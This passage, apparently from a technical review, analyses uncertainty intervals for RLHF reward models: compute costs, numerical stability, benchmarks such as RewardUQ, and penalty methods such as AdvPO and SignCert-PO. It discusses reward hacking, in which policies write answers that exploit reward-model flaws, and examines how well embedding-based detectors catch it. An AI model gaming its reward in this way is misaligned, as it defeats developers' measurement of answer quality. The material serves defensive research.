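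Conformal calibration loses its guarantee when the policy changes, because the new answers no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Giving more weight to held-out answers that the new policy is more likely to write can correct for a known shift, but when the shift is large, there are hardly any such answers. With best-of-12,500 sampling, the selected answer typically ranks in about the top 1/12,500 of what the language model writes for that prompt. A set of 1,000 ordinary held-out answers has about an 8% chance of including one that ranks so high.

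Developers can instead collect new ratings of the current policy's answers and recalibrate. This restores coverage for that policy, but further training changes the answers again, so they would have to keep collecting new ratings and recalibrating.

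## What does it cost to compute?

Collecting ratings is expensive, but anyone who has the reward model and its training data can calculate the widths with little compute. Suppose the encoder has 7 billion parameters, each embedding has d = 4,096 numbers, and the training data are 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 answers. Each prompt and its answer together contain about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The unit of work below is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition.

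The first step is to run the encoder over the training set, which takes about one multiply-add per parameter per token, or 3.5 × 10¹² for one answer (7 × 10¹² operations if multiplications and additions count separately). The next step is to add up the matrices e eᵀ, each with d² entries, and the last is to invert the sum, which takes on the order of d³ multiply-adds.

| Step | How often | Multiply-adds |
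|---|---|---|
| Encode the training answers | Once | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Add up M | Once | 3.4 × 10¹² |
| Invert M | Once | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Encode a new answer | Every answer | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| Compute its width | Every answer | 1.7 × 10⁷ |

Encoding the training set takes nearly all the preparation time. On a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, it takes about four hours, and the other two steps take well under a second at the same speed. Adding up M over the entire training set takes about as much arithmetic as encoding a single answer. Adding up the difference matrix H takes half as long as adding up M, because each pair contributes one difference instead of two embeddings.

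If the encoder was trained along with the head, every training step changed it, so developers have to encode the data again with the final version. A training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as encoding the same text, so this adds about a third of the computation of one training pass. If the encoder was frozen from the start, developers can save the embeddings when they fit the head. Das and colleagues advise storing the embedding differences to avoid repeated passes through the language model. For 100,000 pairs, the differences take up 1.6 GB as 32-bit numbers.

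The inverse matrix takes up 67 MB, compared with 14 GB for the encoder's parameters in 16-bit numbers. The reward model already computes the embedding e to score a new answer, so the only extra work is the quadratic form eᵀM⁻¹e. Zhang and colleagues compute the inverse in advance, so they give this work as order d². The encoder has about 420 times as many parameters as the matrix has entries, and it applies them to each of 500 tokens, so the quadratic form adds about 1/200,000 of the encoder's work.

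### Factorising instead of inverting

The usual advice in numerical computing is to avoid explicit inverses. A Cholesky factorisation writes M as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. It takes about d³/6 multiply-adds, and then

u(e) = ‖v‖, where Lv = e.

Solving for v is easy because the first row of L gives v₁, the second row then gives v₂, and so on. In the earlier example of a hundred long answers that cite sources, with λ = 1, M has 101 on its diagonal and 100 elsewhere. The rows of L are (10.05, 0) and (9.95, 1.41). For the short answer that cites sources, (1,0), the first row gives v₁ = 0.10 and the second gives v₂ = −0.70, so the width is 0.71, as before.

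This form computes u² as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. With an explicit inverse, rounding errors can make eᵀM⁻¹e negative, which leaves the width undefined. The factorisation also stops with an error if rounding has left M with a clearly negative eigenvalue, whereas an inversion routine may return a useless matrix without warning.

### Rounding and the choice of λ

Such errors are likely when M is badly conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. If the numbers in each embedding are typically about 1 in size, the diagonal entries of M are around 200,000. Adjacent 32-bit numbers of that size are 1/64 apart, so adding λ = 0.001 to such an entry does not change it. The regulariser then has no effect, and rounding errors determine the interval widths in directions with little data. Using 64-bit numbers fixes this but doubles the storage to 134 MB.

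Adding the embeddings in a 16-bit format gives the wrong total. In bfloat16, a common format for training neural networks, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Developers should therefore convert the embeddings to a more precise format before adding them.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 64 and λ by 64² leaves all the interval widths unchanged, so λ = 0.001 is a far weaker regulariser for embeddings of length 64 than for embeddings of length 1. Das and colleagues fix λ in their proof but suggest tuning it in practice.

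The correct regulariser in the matrix also depends on whether the training loss is a sum or an average. *RewardUQ*, which tried λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, gives a loss that averages over the comparisons and a matrix that sums over them, with the same λ in both. These do not match, because a regulariser of λ on an average over N comparisons is equivalent to Nλ on the sum. With about 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the matrix that matches the loss would contain 620·I rather than 0.01·I. For an embedding of length 1 in a direction without data, this reduces the width from 10 to 0.04.

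### Adding new comparisons

When a new comparison arrives, developers don't have to invert the matrix again. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

(H + ΔΔᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹Δ)(H⁻¹Δ)ᵀ / (1 + ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ).

This takes about 2d² multiply-adds, or 34 million, instead of 70 billion. In the earlier example with H = diag(1, 101), no annotator had compared a polite answer with a rude one. Adding one such comparison, with Δ = (1, 0), changes the first entry of the inverse from 1 to 1/2, and the width for that difference falls from 1.00 to 0.71. We can compute the new width without the label, because Δ and −Δ give the same ΔΔᵀ.

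The formula also gives a quick way to update the widths of a pool of candidate pairs. If q is a candidate's embedding difference, then

new u(q)² = u(q)² − (q·H⁻¹Δ)² / (1 + u(Δ)²).

Once developers have computed H⁻¹Δ, each candidate takes only d multiply-adds, so a pool of 100,000 candidates takes 4 × 10⁸ instead of 1.7 × 10¹². But rounding errors build up over many updates, so it is sensible to keep H itself and refactorise it from time to time.

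Logistic weights change whenever developers refit the head, which rules out these updates. Das and colleagues and *RewardUQ* leave the weights out for this reason, but this saves little computation when the encoder is large. If the differences are stored, one recomputation for 100,000 pairs takes 1.7 × 10¹² multiply-adds, about half the work of encoding one answer. Recomputing after every comparison, from the first to the 100,000th, would take about an eighth as much computation in total as encoding the data. Developers who collect labels in batches would recompute far less often, so they have little computational reason to accept the narrower intervals that the plain matrix gives.

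Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, keep the weights but process each comparison only once. They replace the full refit with a single small adjustment to the head, and they fix each comparison's weight when that comparison arrives. By their count, computing time grows in proportion to the number of comparisons T, compared with T² log T for the theoretical version of Das and colleagues' algorithm, and storage does not grow with T. The disadvantage is that the earliest comparisons keep weights computed from a head trained on very little data.

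All these shortcuts assume a frozen encoder. If developers retrain the encoder, every embedding changes and they have to encode the training set again.

### Smaller approximations

For very large d, one can keep only the k directions with the most data and treat all the others alike:

u(e)² ≈ Σ_{j≤k} (v_j·e)² / (λ + s_j) + ‖e_rest‖² / (λ + s̄).

Here e_rest is the part of the embedding outside the k directions, and s̄ is a single value that replaces the eigenvalues of all the remaining directions. With k = 256, storage falls to about 4 MB, and computing the width of each interval takes a million multiply-adds.

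Dropping the last term would be a serious mistake, because the least familiar answers would then seem the most certain. In the three-axis example with k = 1, the true widths for (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are 0.45 and 1.00. Setting s̄ = 0 gives 1.00 for both, which is cautious. Dropping the last term gives zero for both.

At d = 4,096, there is little reason to approximate the quadratic form, because the full form adds negligible computation compared with running the encoder. Approximations become necessary when the analysis also covers the encoder's parameters, because a matrix for all 7 billion of them would take up 2 × 10²⁰ bytes. Ono and colleagues found that just computing a separate gradient over all the parameters for each answer quickly exhausted memory, even with fairly small reward models.

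Subsampling is more useful because developers have fewer answers to encode. They can encode a random tenth and multiply the sum by ten. If the embeddings were Gaussian and λ negligible, 20,000 answers would give intervals about 11% wider on average than all 200,000 would.

The sample used to estimate M has to be several times larger than d. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 random training points for a Gaussian process that they compared with their interval. The Gaussian process requires an n-by-n kernel matrix, which would take up 160 GB for 200,000 answers, so they had good reason to subsample. But 2,000 embeddings span at most 2,000 directions, so if they had estimated M from the same sample, more than half of the 4,096 directions would have appeared to contain no data.

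### Comparison with ensembles

Five separate reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up 70 GB and require five encoder passes per answer. One such model with its matrix takes up about 14 GB and requires one pass. An ensemble of small add-on adapters still requires one pass per member. Because of the computation involved, *RewardUQ* tested an eight-member adapter ensemble only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, but it tested its frozen-encoder methods on models with up to 32 billion.

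A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of its own spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five members. Reducing this error to 10% would take 201 members. The width is computed from a formula, so it has no sampling error of this kind, though it can still be wrong for other reasons.

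Ensembles whose members share one frozen encoder and differ only in their heads need a single encoder pass and little extra memory. *RewardUQ* used 20 small networks as heads, enough to reduce the relative error of the variance to about 32%. With d = 4,096, these heads would take about 11 million multiply-adds per answer, slightly fewer than the quadratic form, so compute is no reason to prefer either method.

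### Measured step times

A training method that uses the interval can still be noticeably slower than ordinary training. Ono and colleagues measured the average time for one step of policy training on eight GPUs, with Reddit posts to summarise:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain method (Dr.GRPO) | 7.54 s | 10.67 s |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 7.48 s | 10.76 s |
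| AdvPO | 10.93 s | 16.32 s |
| SignCert-PO | 7.47 s | 10.78 s |

AdvPO took 45% longer than the plain method with Pythia and 53% longer with Qwen. This adds almost two hours to a Pythia run of 2,000 steps.

The quadratic form cannot be the cause. Pythia 1B's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so computing even 1,000 widths per step would take about a millisecond or less. SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' own method, also computes a reliability measure from the last-layer embeddings, and it was as fast as the plain method.

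Ono and colleagues attribute the extra time to AdvPO's modified optimisation procedure but do not break it down. AdvPO trains against the least favourable head in the ellipsoid. It subtracts the average embedding of a set of reference answers from the average for the policy's answers, multiplies the result by M⁻¹ once, and then adjusts each score with a dot product. This takes less arithmetic than computing a separate width for every answer, but no reward is final until the reward model has encoded the whole batch. The reward model also has to encode the reference answers, unless developers do so in advance. These steps probably account for no more than three seconds. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO and wrote their own, so a better implementation might be faster.

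The ensemble's times should also be read with caution, because its three members in the Pythia experiment had 410 million parameters each, which made them together about as large as the single reward model. Three full-sized members would have needed more memory and computation.

Tuning the radius can take much more compute than any of these steps. Zhang and colleagues report that policy training took roughly two days on eight GPUs. Trying all four of their values for b² would therefore take about eight days on the same GPUs.

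### Access to the training data

Some developers cannot compute the matrix because they use a reward model that somebody else trained. Ono and colleagues point out that the training data for such models is often unavailable. They designed SignCert-PO to work without that data, so it cannot account for where the training data lies.

Interval widths computed from another preference dataset would show how well that dataset covers an answer, but the reward model may have learned from quite different data. A developer can instead freeze the third-party encoder and fit a new head to their own comparisons, as *RewardUQ* did with the Skywork reward models. The interval then applies to the new head's scores. It does not reflect what the original head learned from its training data, which was about 26 million pairs for the Skywork models.

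Even with access, encoding a dataset of that size with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 42 days on one GPU at the rate assumed above, so subsampling would be the obvious choice.

The original developers could solve the problem by publishing the matrix with the model. At 67 MB, it would add about half a percent to the download, and they would not have to release any prompts, answers or labels.

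## Do the intervals track the real errors of reward models?

Because developers tune the radius, they have to measure how often an interval contains the true score. Even when that rate is unknown, the width is useful if answers with wider intervals have larger errors. Tests on real reward models have mostly looked for some version of this relationship, often only in averages over many answers.

### The width during a training run

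Zhang and colleagues tested the width when they introduced AdvPO in 2024. They used Anthropic HH, which has 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, which has summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset, they trained a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters, sampled preference labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, and mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They then trained a proxy with 7 billion parameters on these labels. The proxy's validation accuracy was 69% for Anthropic HH and 76% for TL;DR.

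They then trained a policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps, with no KL penalty, to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Every ten steps they saved some of the policy's answers and computed their proxy reward, gold reward and interval width. On both datasets, the interval width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew.

An ensemble of three 3B reward models, chosen so that their combined size roughly matched the proxy's, tracked the gap less well. On TL;DR, the models' disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 3B models were too small to learn the preferences well. The gap also seems to have been measured for the 7B proxy throughout, so the ensemble had to predict the errors of a model it did not include.

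The experiment shows that interval width tracks overoptimization during a training run, but so would anything else that grows during training, including the number of steps. Answer length might have tracked it too, because policies often write longer answers as training goes on.

A correlation across a whole run can therefore be high even if the width is useless for comparing answers from the same training step. Suppose researchers save answers at two steps. At the earlier step, widths average 0.2 and the proxy is right on average. At the later step, widths average 0.6 and the proxy overrates answers by an average of three points. Within each step, widths have a standard deviation of 0.1, errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. Pooling the answers still gives a correlation of 0.74 between width and error. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare answers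 of similar length from the same step.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Flipping 30% of labels changes a preference probability of p to 0.3 + 0.4p. An answer that leads by three points on the gold model's scale would win 95% of comparisons before the flips but only 68% after them, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.76 points. A proxy that fitted these labels perfectly would therefore understate the lead by more than two points, even for the most familiar answers. The two models' scores for a prompt can also differ by a constant. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of coverage, which would have to put the two models on the same scale and then check how often the interval for the difference between two answers contains the gold difference.

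Zhang and colleagues compared the interval width with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process fitted to the embeddings of 2,000 random training points. The Gaussian process's kernel treats two answers as related only if their embeddings are close, so its uncertainty is high anywhere far from those points. On Anthropic HH it performed about as well as the width. On TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed and the width stayed low. They took this as a reason to prefer the width.

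That reading may be right, but a score with high uncertainty can still be correct. By step 500 the policy may have been writing answers that were unlike the 2,000 training points but that the proxy still happened to score correctly. In that case, the Gaussian process's high uncertainty was an early warning rather than a false alarm. A single run isn't enough to tell which it was.

### A benchmark for uncertainty methods

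*RewardUQ* compared the linear head with three other methods on fixed pairs of answers, without training a policy. Two are ensembles, one of 20 small networks on a frozen encoder and one of eight add-on LoRA adapters. The third is dropout, which switches off random parts of the embedding 20 times and measures how much the score varies. The dropout method has no reward head, and its score depends on how much more probable an answer is under a fine-tuned language model than under the original one.

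Some of the encoders were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were Skywork models, which are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already tuned as reward models. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000). The researchers chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback and tested everything on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

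They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers did not overlap. Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and it is confident about 400 of those 800 and about 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its "confident and true" rate is then 40% and its "confident and false" rate is 4%. A good method has a high first rate and a low second one. To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the two with the accuracy A in a single score,

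CT / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2A),

where CT and CF are the two rates. In the example, the score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37.

The linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. Results also depended heavily on the encoder. With general-purpose Qwen3 encoders, the linear head and the ensemble of small networks did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also adapt the language model. The linear head and the ensemble improved in both accuracy and the "confident and true" rate with Skywork encoders. Larger encoders brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

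These results do not show that the linear head has the best error bars, because the ranking score gives so much weight to confidence. If all the widths in the example were zero, every prediction would be confident, and the two rates would be 80% and 20%. The score would then be 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40, higher than with the intervals, even though five times as many wrong predictions would count as confident.

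The rates also depend on the radius, which was 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout. A smaller radius makes more predictions count as confident, right or wrong. A fairer comparison would measure how well each method's interval widths separate right predictions from wrong ones, and that does not depend on the radius.

### The bound-calibration error

*RewardUQ* also checked the intervals against the labels. It grouped answer pairs with similar upper bounds on the probability that the first answer is preferred, then compared each group's average bound with the share of its pairs in which the first answer was actually preferred. A group's error is the amount by which this share exceeds the average bound, or zero if it doesn't. The bound-calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by group size. Each pair is counted in both orders, so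 checking the lower bounds would give the same result.

This error was below 0.01 for every method on the two encoders that *RewardUQ* examined most closely, the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. It was usually below 0.04 across all the experiments, but rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

These errors are low, but the measure penalises only bounds that are too tight. An interval from 0% to 100% for every pair would therefore have zero error. *RewardUQ*'s bounds are looser than necessary because they combine separate intervals for the two answers.

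A reward model with no intervals can also do well. Suppose all widths are zero, so that the upper bound equals the prediction, and the model predicts 70% for a group of pairs where the true share is 65%. The error in this order is zero because the upper bound is above the true share. In the reverse order, the prediction is 30% and the true share is 35%, so the error is 5 points. The average over both orders is 2.5 points, half the ordinary calibration error, which counts deviations in either direction. *RewardUQ* reports ordinary calibration errors that are mostly below 0.10. A model with an ordinary error of 0.08 and no intervals would therefore have a bound-calibration error of 0.04.

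Grouping can also hide violations. Suppose a group has an upper bound of 75%, and the true preference probability is 90% for half its pairs and 50% for the other half. The bound is wrong for half the pairs, but the average probability is 70%, so the measured error is zero. Finding the violations would require several labels per pair, or grouping the pairs by something other than the bound, such as topic or answer length.

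A benchmark also contains few of the answers that optimisation would find. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets a score several points too high, with a narrow interval. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs would include about six such answers, which would hardly change the calibration error. But if a language model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one has this error, and best-of-1,000 sampling would then probably select it. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a good fit to existing labels is not enough, because the reward model must remain reliable on the answers that optimisation will lead the policy to produce.

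*RewardUQ* left out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from other things that affect a training run. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but the calibration results apply only to answers like those in RewardBench.

### Embedding distance as a sign of reward hacking

Other researchers have tested whether the distance between embeddings can identify answers that exploit a reward model's flaws (often called reward hacking). This is a harder test than tracking the average over a run, because the detector has to pick out individual answers.

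The strongest positive result comes from the information-bottleneck reward models of Miao and colleagues, which compress each answer into 128 or 256 numbers. The answers that GPT-4 flagged as repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other answers from the same trained policy, so the number of training steps cannot explain the difference. Answer length might explain it, at least for the repetitive answers. The Mahalanobis distance also separated flagged from ordinary answers much better than Euclidean distance, for which the two groups overlapped heavily. This favours measures like the interval width, which divide each direction by the amount of data in it.

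To monitor training, Miao and colleagues count the share of the policy's answers that are outliers, meaning their distance is too large to be plausible for the starting model. If the starting model's compressed embeddings are Gaussian with 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 and exceeds the outlier threshold of about 168 for only 1% of its answers. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and stopping at that point gave better policies. However, more than 1% of the starting model's ordinary answers may count as outliers, because the researchers remove its most extreme answers before the test to make the distribution closer to Gaussian.

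They also argue that their distance is nearly the same as the width from H. If the chosen and rejected embeddings in each pair are independent and average zero, then

Σ ΔΔᵀ ≈ 2 Σ e eᵀ,

where the right-hand sum runs over the same number of answers from the starting model. A bottleneck pushes the average towards zero, but two answers to the same prompt are not independent. If their components in some direction have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has only a tenth of the variance that this formula assumes. With a small λ, the width from H in that direction is then about 3.2 times what the formula implies. The distance is therefore a poor substitute for the width in directions that the prompt largely determines.

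The method failed when Miao and colleagues examined an ordinary reward model, trained without the bottleneck. The embeddings were more scattered, and the outliers did not reliably correspond to the answers that GPT-4 had flagged. They conclude that the outlier pattern is specific to their kind of reward model. This matters because developers would normally compute the interval from an ordinary reward model's embeddings. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, and they did not compute u(e).

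This result is compatible with AdvPO's. The average interval can widen as a policy drifts from the training data, even if the answers with the widest intervals are not the ones that exploit the reward model. In that case, a developer could use the average width to decide when to stop training, but not which answers to discard.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, obtained better results from ordinary reward models with a different measure of unfamiliarity. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of answers that the language model typically writes. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the score. They tested this with best-of-n sampling on questions with known correct answers. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics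 problems.

| Basis for choosing among 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Smallest prediction error | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Score minus error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The percentages are the share of selected answers that were correct. This test compares answers to the same prompt from the same language model, and correctness does not depend on another model's rating. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score worked best. The error therefore helps avoid bad answers, but this may be mostly because typical answers are a safer choice when the reward model is unreliable. This result is not evidence that the error measures how wrong a particular score is.

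When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the method recovered much less of the lost accuracy. At one penalty setting, the selected answers on GSM8K were correct 74.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. So an ordinary reward model's internal representation contains information about which answers to distrust, even if the outliers in Miao and colleagues' plot did not show it.

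More accurate predictors did not detect unfamiliar answers better. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simpler ones but gave lower final accuracies (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become good enough to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers too.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a long, wrong answer had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates and fell to 996th place after the penalty. The answer also didn't give its result in the format the prompt required, and they think this is probably why the prediction error was large. A wrong answer in the correct format might have gone undetected.

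## Does using the interval in policy training produce better policies?

The simplest way to use the interval is to train the policy on its lower end,

ŵ·e − b·u(e),

instead of on the score itself. Suppose b = 2, one answer scores 3.0 with a width of 1.0, and another scores 2.5 with a width of 0.1. Their lower ends are 1.0 and 2.3, so training now favours the second answer. The rest of the training procedure stays the same, because each answer still gets a single number as its reward.

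Choosing answers by the lower ends of their intervals protects against overrated answers. Suppose every interval contains the true score and a developer picks the candidate with the highest lower end. Let e* be the embedding of the truly best candidate. The pick's true score is at least its own lower end, which is at least the lower end for e*, which is at most 2b·u(e*) below the best candidate's true score. This bound holds however badly the reward model overrates the other candidates. If the developer instead picks the candidate with the highest reward-model score, its true score can be as much as b·u(e*) + b·u(e) below the best, where e is the pick's embedding, and u(e) may be very large for an overrated answer. So the lower-end rule works well if the training data cover good answers, even if they leave out many kinds of bad ones.

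### Selecting among candidates

Liu, Lu and Sun proved a bound of this kind for best-of-n sampling and tested the rule. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, selected answers with the head they had fitted to PRISM, and rated the selected answers with a separate gold model. Selecting by the lower end of the 95% interval gave a higher gold reward than selecting by the score at all five numbers of candidates they tried, for example 254.7 against 253.0 with 20 candidates and 249.7 against 244.3 with 128. They also combined the rule with three other penalties, and it helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. These gains are small, and the rule did not prevent overoptimization, since the gold reward fell by about 50 points between 40 and 128 candidates under both rules. One possible reason is that the interval widths hardly varied. If all candidates have intervals of equal width, the lower ends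 rank them exactly as the scores do. In the two examples printed in the paper, the intervals for score differences have almost the same half-width.

Yu and colleagues' unfamiliarity penalty, which uses prediction error instead of the interval, reduced the decline more. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 7.7 points below its peak with the reward score alone and 1.5 points below with the penalty.

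### Training on lower ends

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with other methods, including training on the lower ends of the intervals. They trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on the human labels in Anthropic HH and TL;DR, then trained policies of the same size with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. To compare two policies, they had both answer the same prompts, 200 from HH and 100 from TL;DR, and showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. If GPT-4 chose the same answer both times, they used that choice. Otherwise, they used the majority choice of three people.

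The policy trained on the lower ends of the intervals won 33.5% of its comparisons with plain PPO on HH and lost 27.0%; the rest were ties. That is 67 wins to 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On TL;DR, it won 50% and lost 30%. It also beat a policy trained with a per-answer penalty from an ensemble of three 3B reward models, by 39.5% to 31.0% on HH and 64% to 26% on TL;DR.

Miao and colleagues also penalise each answer separately, according to its distance from the starting model's answers in their compressed embedding space. They show that this is equivalent to scoring each answer with the worst weights in a confidence set, provided the head is linear and their assumptions about the embeddings hold.

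### One adversary for the whole policy

The lower end of an answer's interval is its score under the weights that are worst for that answer. Those weights may be the best for another answer, and only one set of weights is true. AdvPO therefore evaluates all the policy's answers with the same weights, the ones least favorable to the policy as a whole.

For each prompt, let v = e − e_ref be the difference between the embedding of the policy's answer and that of a reference answer. Let g be the average of v over prompts and answers. Under weights w, the policy's average lead over the references is w·g. AdvPO trains the policy to maximise

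min { w·g : ‖w − ŵ‖_M ≤ b } − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

An imaginary adversary picks w from the ellipsoid, and the policy has to do well against that choice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum is

ŵ·g − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and the adversary reaches it with the weights

ŵ − b·M⁻¹g/u(g).

In each training step, developers estimate g from a batch of answers, compute these weights, and use them to score the batch. An answer with embedding e then gets the reward

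ŵ·e − b·eᵀM⁻¹g/u(g).

The weights change from step to step as the policy changes. Holding them fixed within a step still gives the correct gradient, because M⁻¹g/u(g) is the gradient of u(g) with respect to g. Zhang and colleagues also rescale the penalised rewards to their original size. Without the rescaling, subtracting the penalty would act partly like a lower learning rate.

The shared penalty is never larger than the average of the per-answer penalties. The width is the length of a vector after multiplication by M^−½, so it obeys the triangle inequality, and the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths:

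b·u(average of v) ≤ b·(average of u(v)).

For example, suppose the policy is trained with the three-axis data from earlier, where M = diag(101, 5, 1), and writes two answers equally often, with deviations from the reference of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Each deviation has width 1, so the per-answer penalty averages b. The average deviation is zero, so the shared penalty is zero. This is correct for the average score because the third weight, whatever its value, adds to one score what it subtracts from the other.

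The shared penalty grows if the policy starts to favour the first answer. When the policy produces that answer with probability p, the penalty is b·|2p − 1|, which reaches b at p = 1. The shared penalty therefore increases when the policy drifts in an unfamiliar direction, but not when its answers are merely varied.

If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, both penalties give valid lower bounds on the policy's average true lead over the references. The shared penalty gives the higher bound, and no higher bound is possible without more information, because the adversary's weights are in the ellipsoid and so could be the true ones. Since g is an average of differences, the bound should use H, but AdvPO uses M.

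### What the reference answers do

AdvPO also works without references, with g equal to the policy's average embedding. But the penalty then pulls that average towards the origin of the embedding space, and the origin has no particular meaning.

Suppose the references have an average embedding of (1, 1, 0) and the policy an average of (1, 1, 0.2), with ŵ = (2, 1, 0) and b = 2. The policy differs from the references only along the third axis, where there are no training data.

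| | g | Adversary's weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | (1, 1, 0.2) | (1.96, 0.20, −0.80) | 1.0 |
| With references | (0, 0, 0.2) | (2, 1, −2) | 0.4 |

Without references, the adversary removes most of the second weight, so training stops rewarding a quality that good answers have. With references, the adversary keeps the first two weights unchanged and penalises only what the policy has changed.

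Zhang and colleagues say that the references must have a positive true reward on average. This condition has little meaning when the labels are comparisons, because comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined. It is more useful to say that the policy beats the references on average if ŵ·g − b·u(g) is positive and the ellipsoid contains the true weights. This result is useful only if the references are good. They can be answers that annotators preferred or that the starting model wrote.

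### AdvPO's comparisons

The gold reward under plain PPO rose and then fell on both datasets when a gold model was the judge and there was no KL penalty. Under AdvPO, the reward did not fall, and the policy stayed closer to the starting model. Zhang and colleagues again used mixed GPT-4 and human judgements to evaluate the policies trained on human labels. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost.

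| Opponent | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Lower end for each answer | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO won every comparison. On HH, it had 62 wins to plain PPO's 40. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

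It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the interval. PPO with reference answers subtracts the reference's score from the policy's but has no adversary. For a fixed reward model, this subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, though it can make training more stable. On TL;DR, AdvPO's lead shrinks from 75–18 against plain PPO to 55–39 against PPO with reference answers, so the references probably account for much of the larger gap. Over both datasets, AdvPO beat PPO with reference answers on 126 prompts and lost on 89. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. The adversary therefore probably helps too, but less than one would think from the comparison with plain PPO.

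The comparison with per-answer lower ends has a similar problem. AdvPO has a milder penalty, but it also uses reference answers, which the description of the per-answer version does not mention. On TL;DR, AdvPO without references lost 17–74 to the full version, so the references alone could explain the 67–30 result. Comparing AdvPO without references to the per-answer version would have tested the milder penalty on its own, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

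They also chose the final policies differently. For PPO, they used only the proxy reward on held-out prompts, while for AdvPO they also required that the average uncertainty had not kept rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from using the interval's width to decide when to stop, and they could have done the same for plain PPO.

### The objection to a shared adversary

Ono and colleagues argue that a shared adversary cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. They analyse a simpler case with no reference answers, in which the adversary can move the head by up to ε in any direction. The penalty is then ε times the length of the policy's average embedding, and its gradient pushes all answers along a single direction. They conclude that an answer whose ranking is almost certain gets the same penalty as one whose ranking could easily change.

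This is too strong as a description of AdvPO, because the penalty on an answer depends on how far its embedding lies along the policy's drift. But the penalty does not depend on the answer's own width, which matters for rare exploits. In the three-axis example, suppose the policy's answers deviate by (0, 0.5, 0) on 99% of prompts and by (0, 0, 1) on the remaining 1%, where they exploit a flaw in the reward model. The average deviation is (0, 0.495, 0.01). With b = 2, the shared adversary subtracts only 0.09 points from an exploiting answer, while a per-answer penalty would subtract 2 points. If exploiting the flaw raises the score by one point, only the per-answer penalty removes the incentive to do so. The shared penalty would start to become effective once the exploit had spread to many more prompts.

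### An adversary for each answer

Their alternative, SignCert-PO, gives every answer its own adversary. It modifies Dr.GRPO, a training algorithm that makes an answer more or less likely according to the sign of its advantage A, its score minus the group average. Each adversary moves the head by up to ε in the direction that does most to reverse this sign. Since A = w·(e − ē), where ē is the group's average embedding, a positive advantage becomes

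A − ε‖e − ē‖,

and a negative one becomes A + ε‖e − ē‖.

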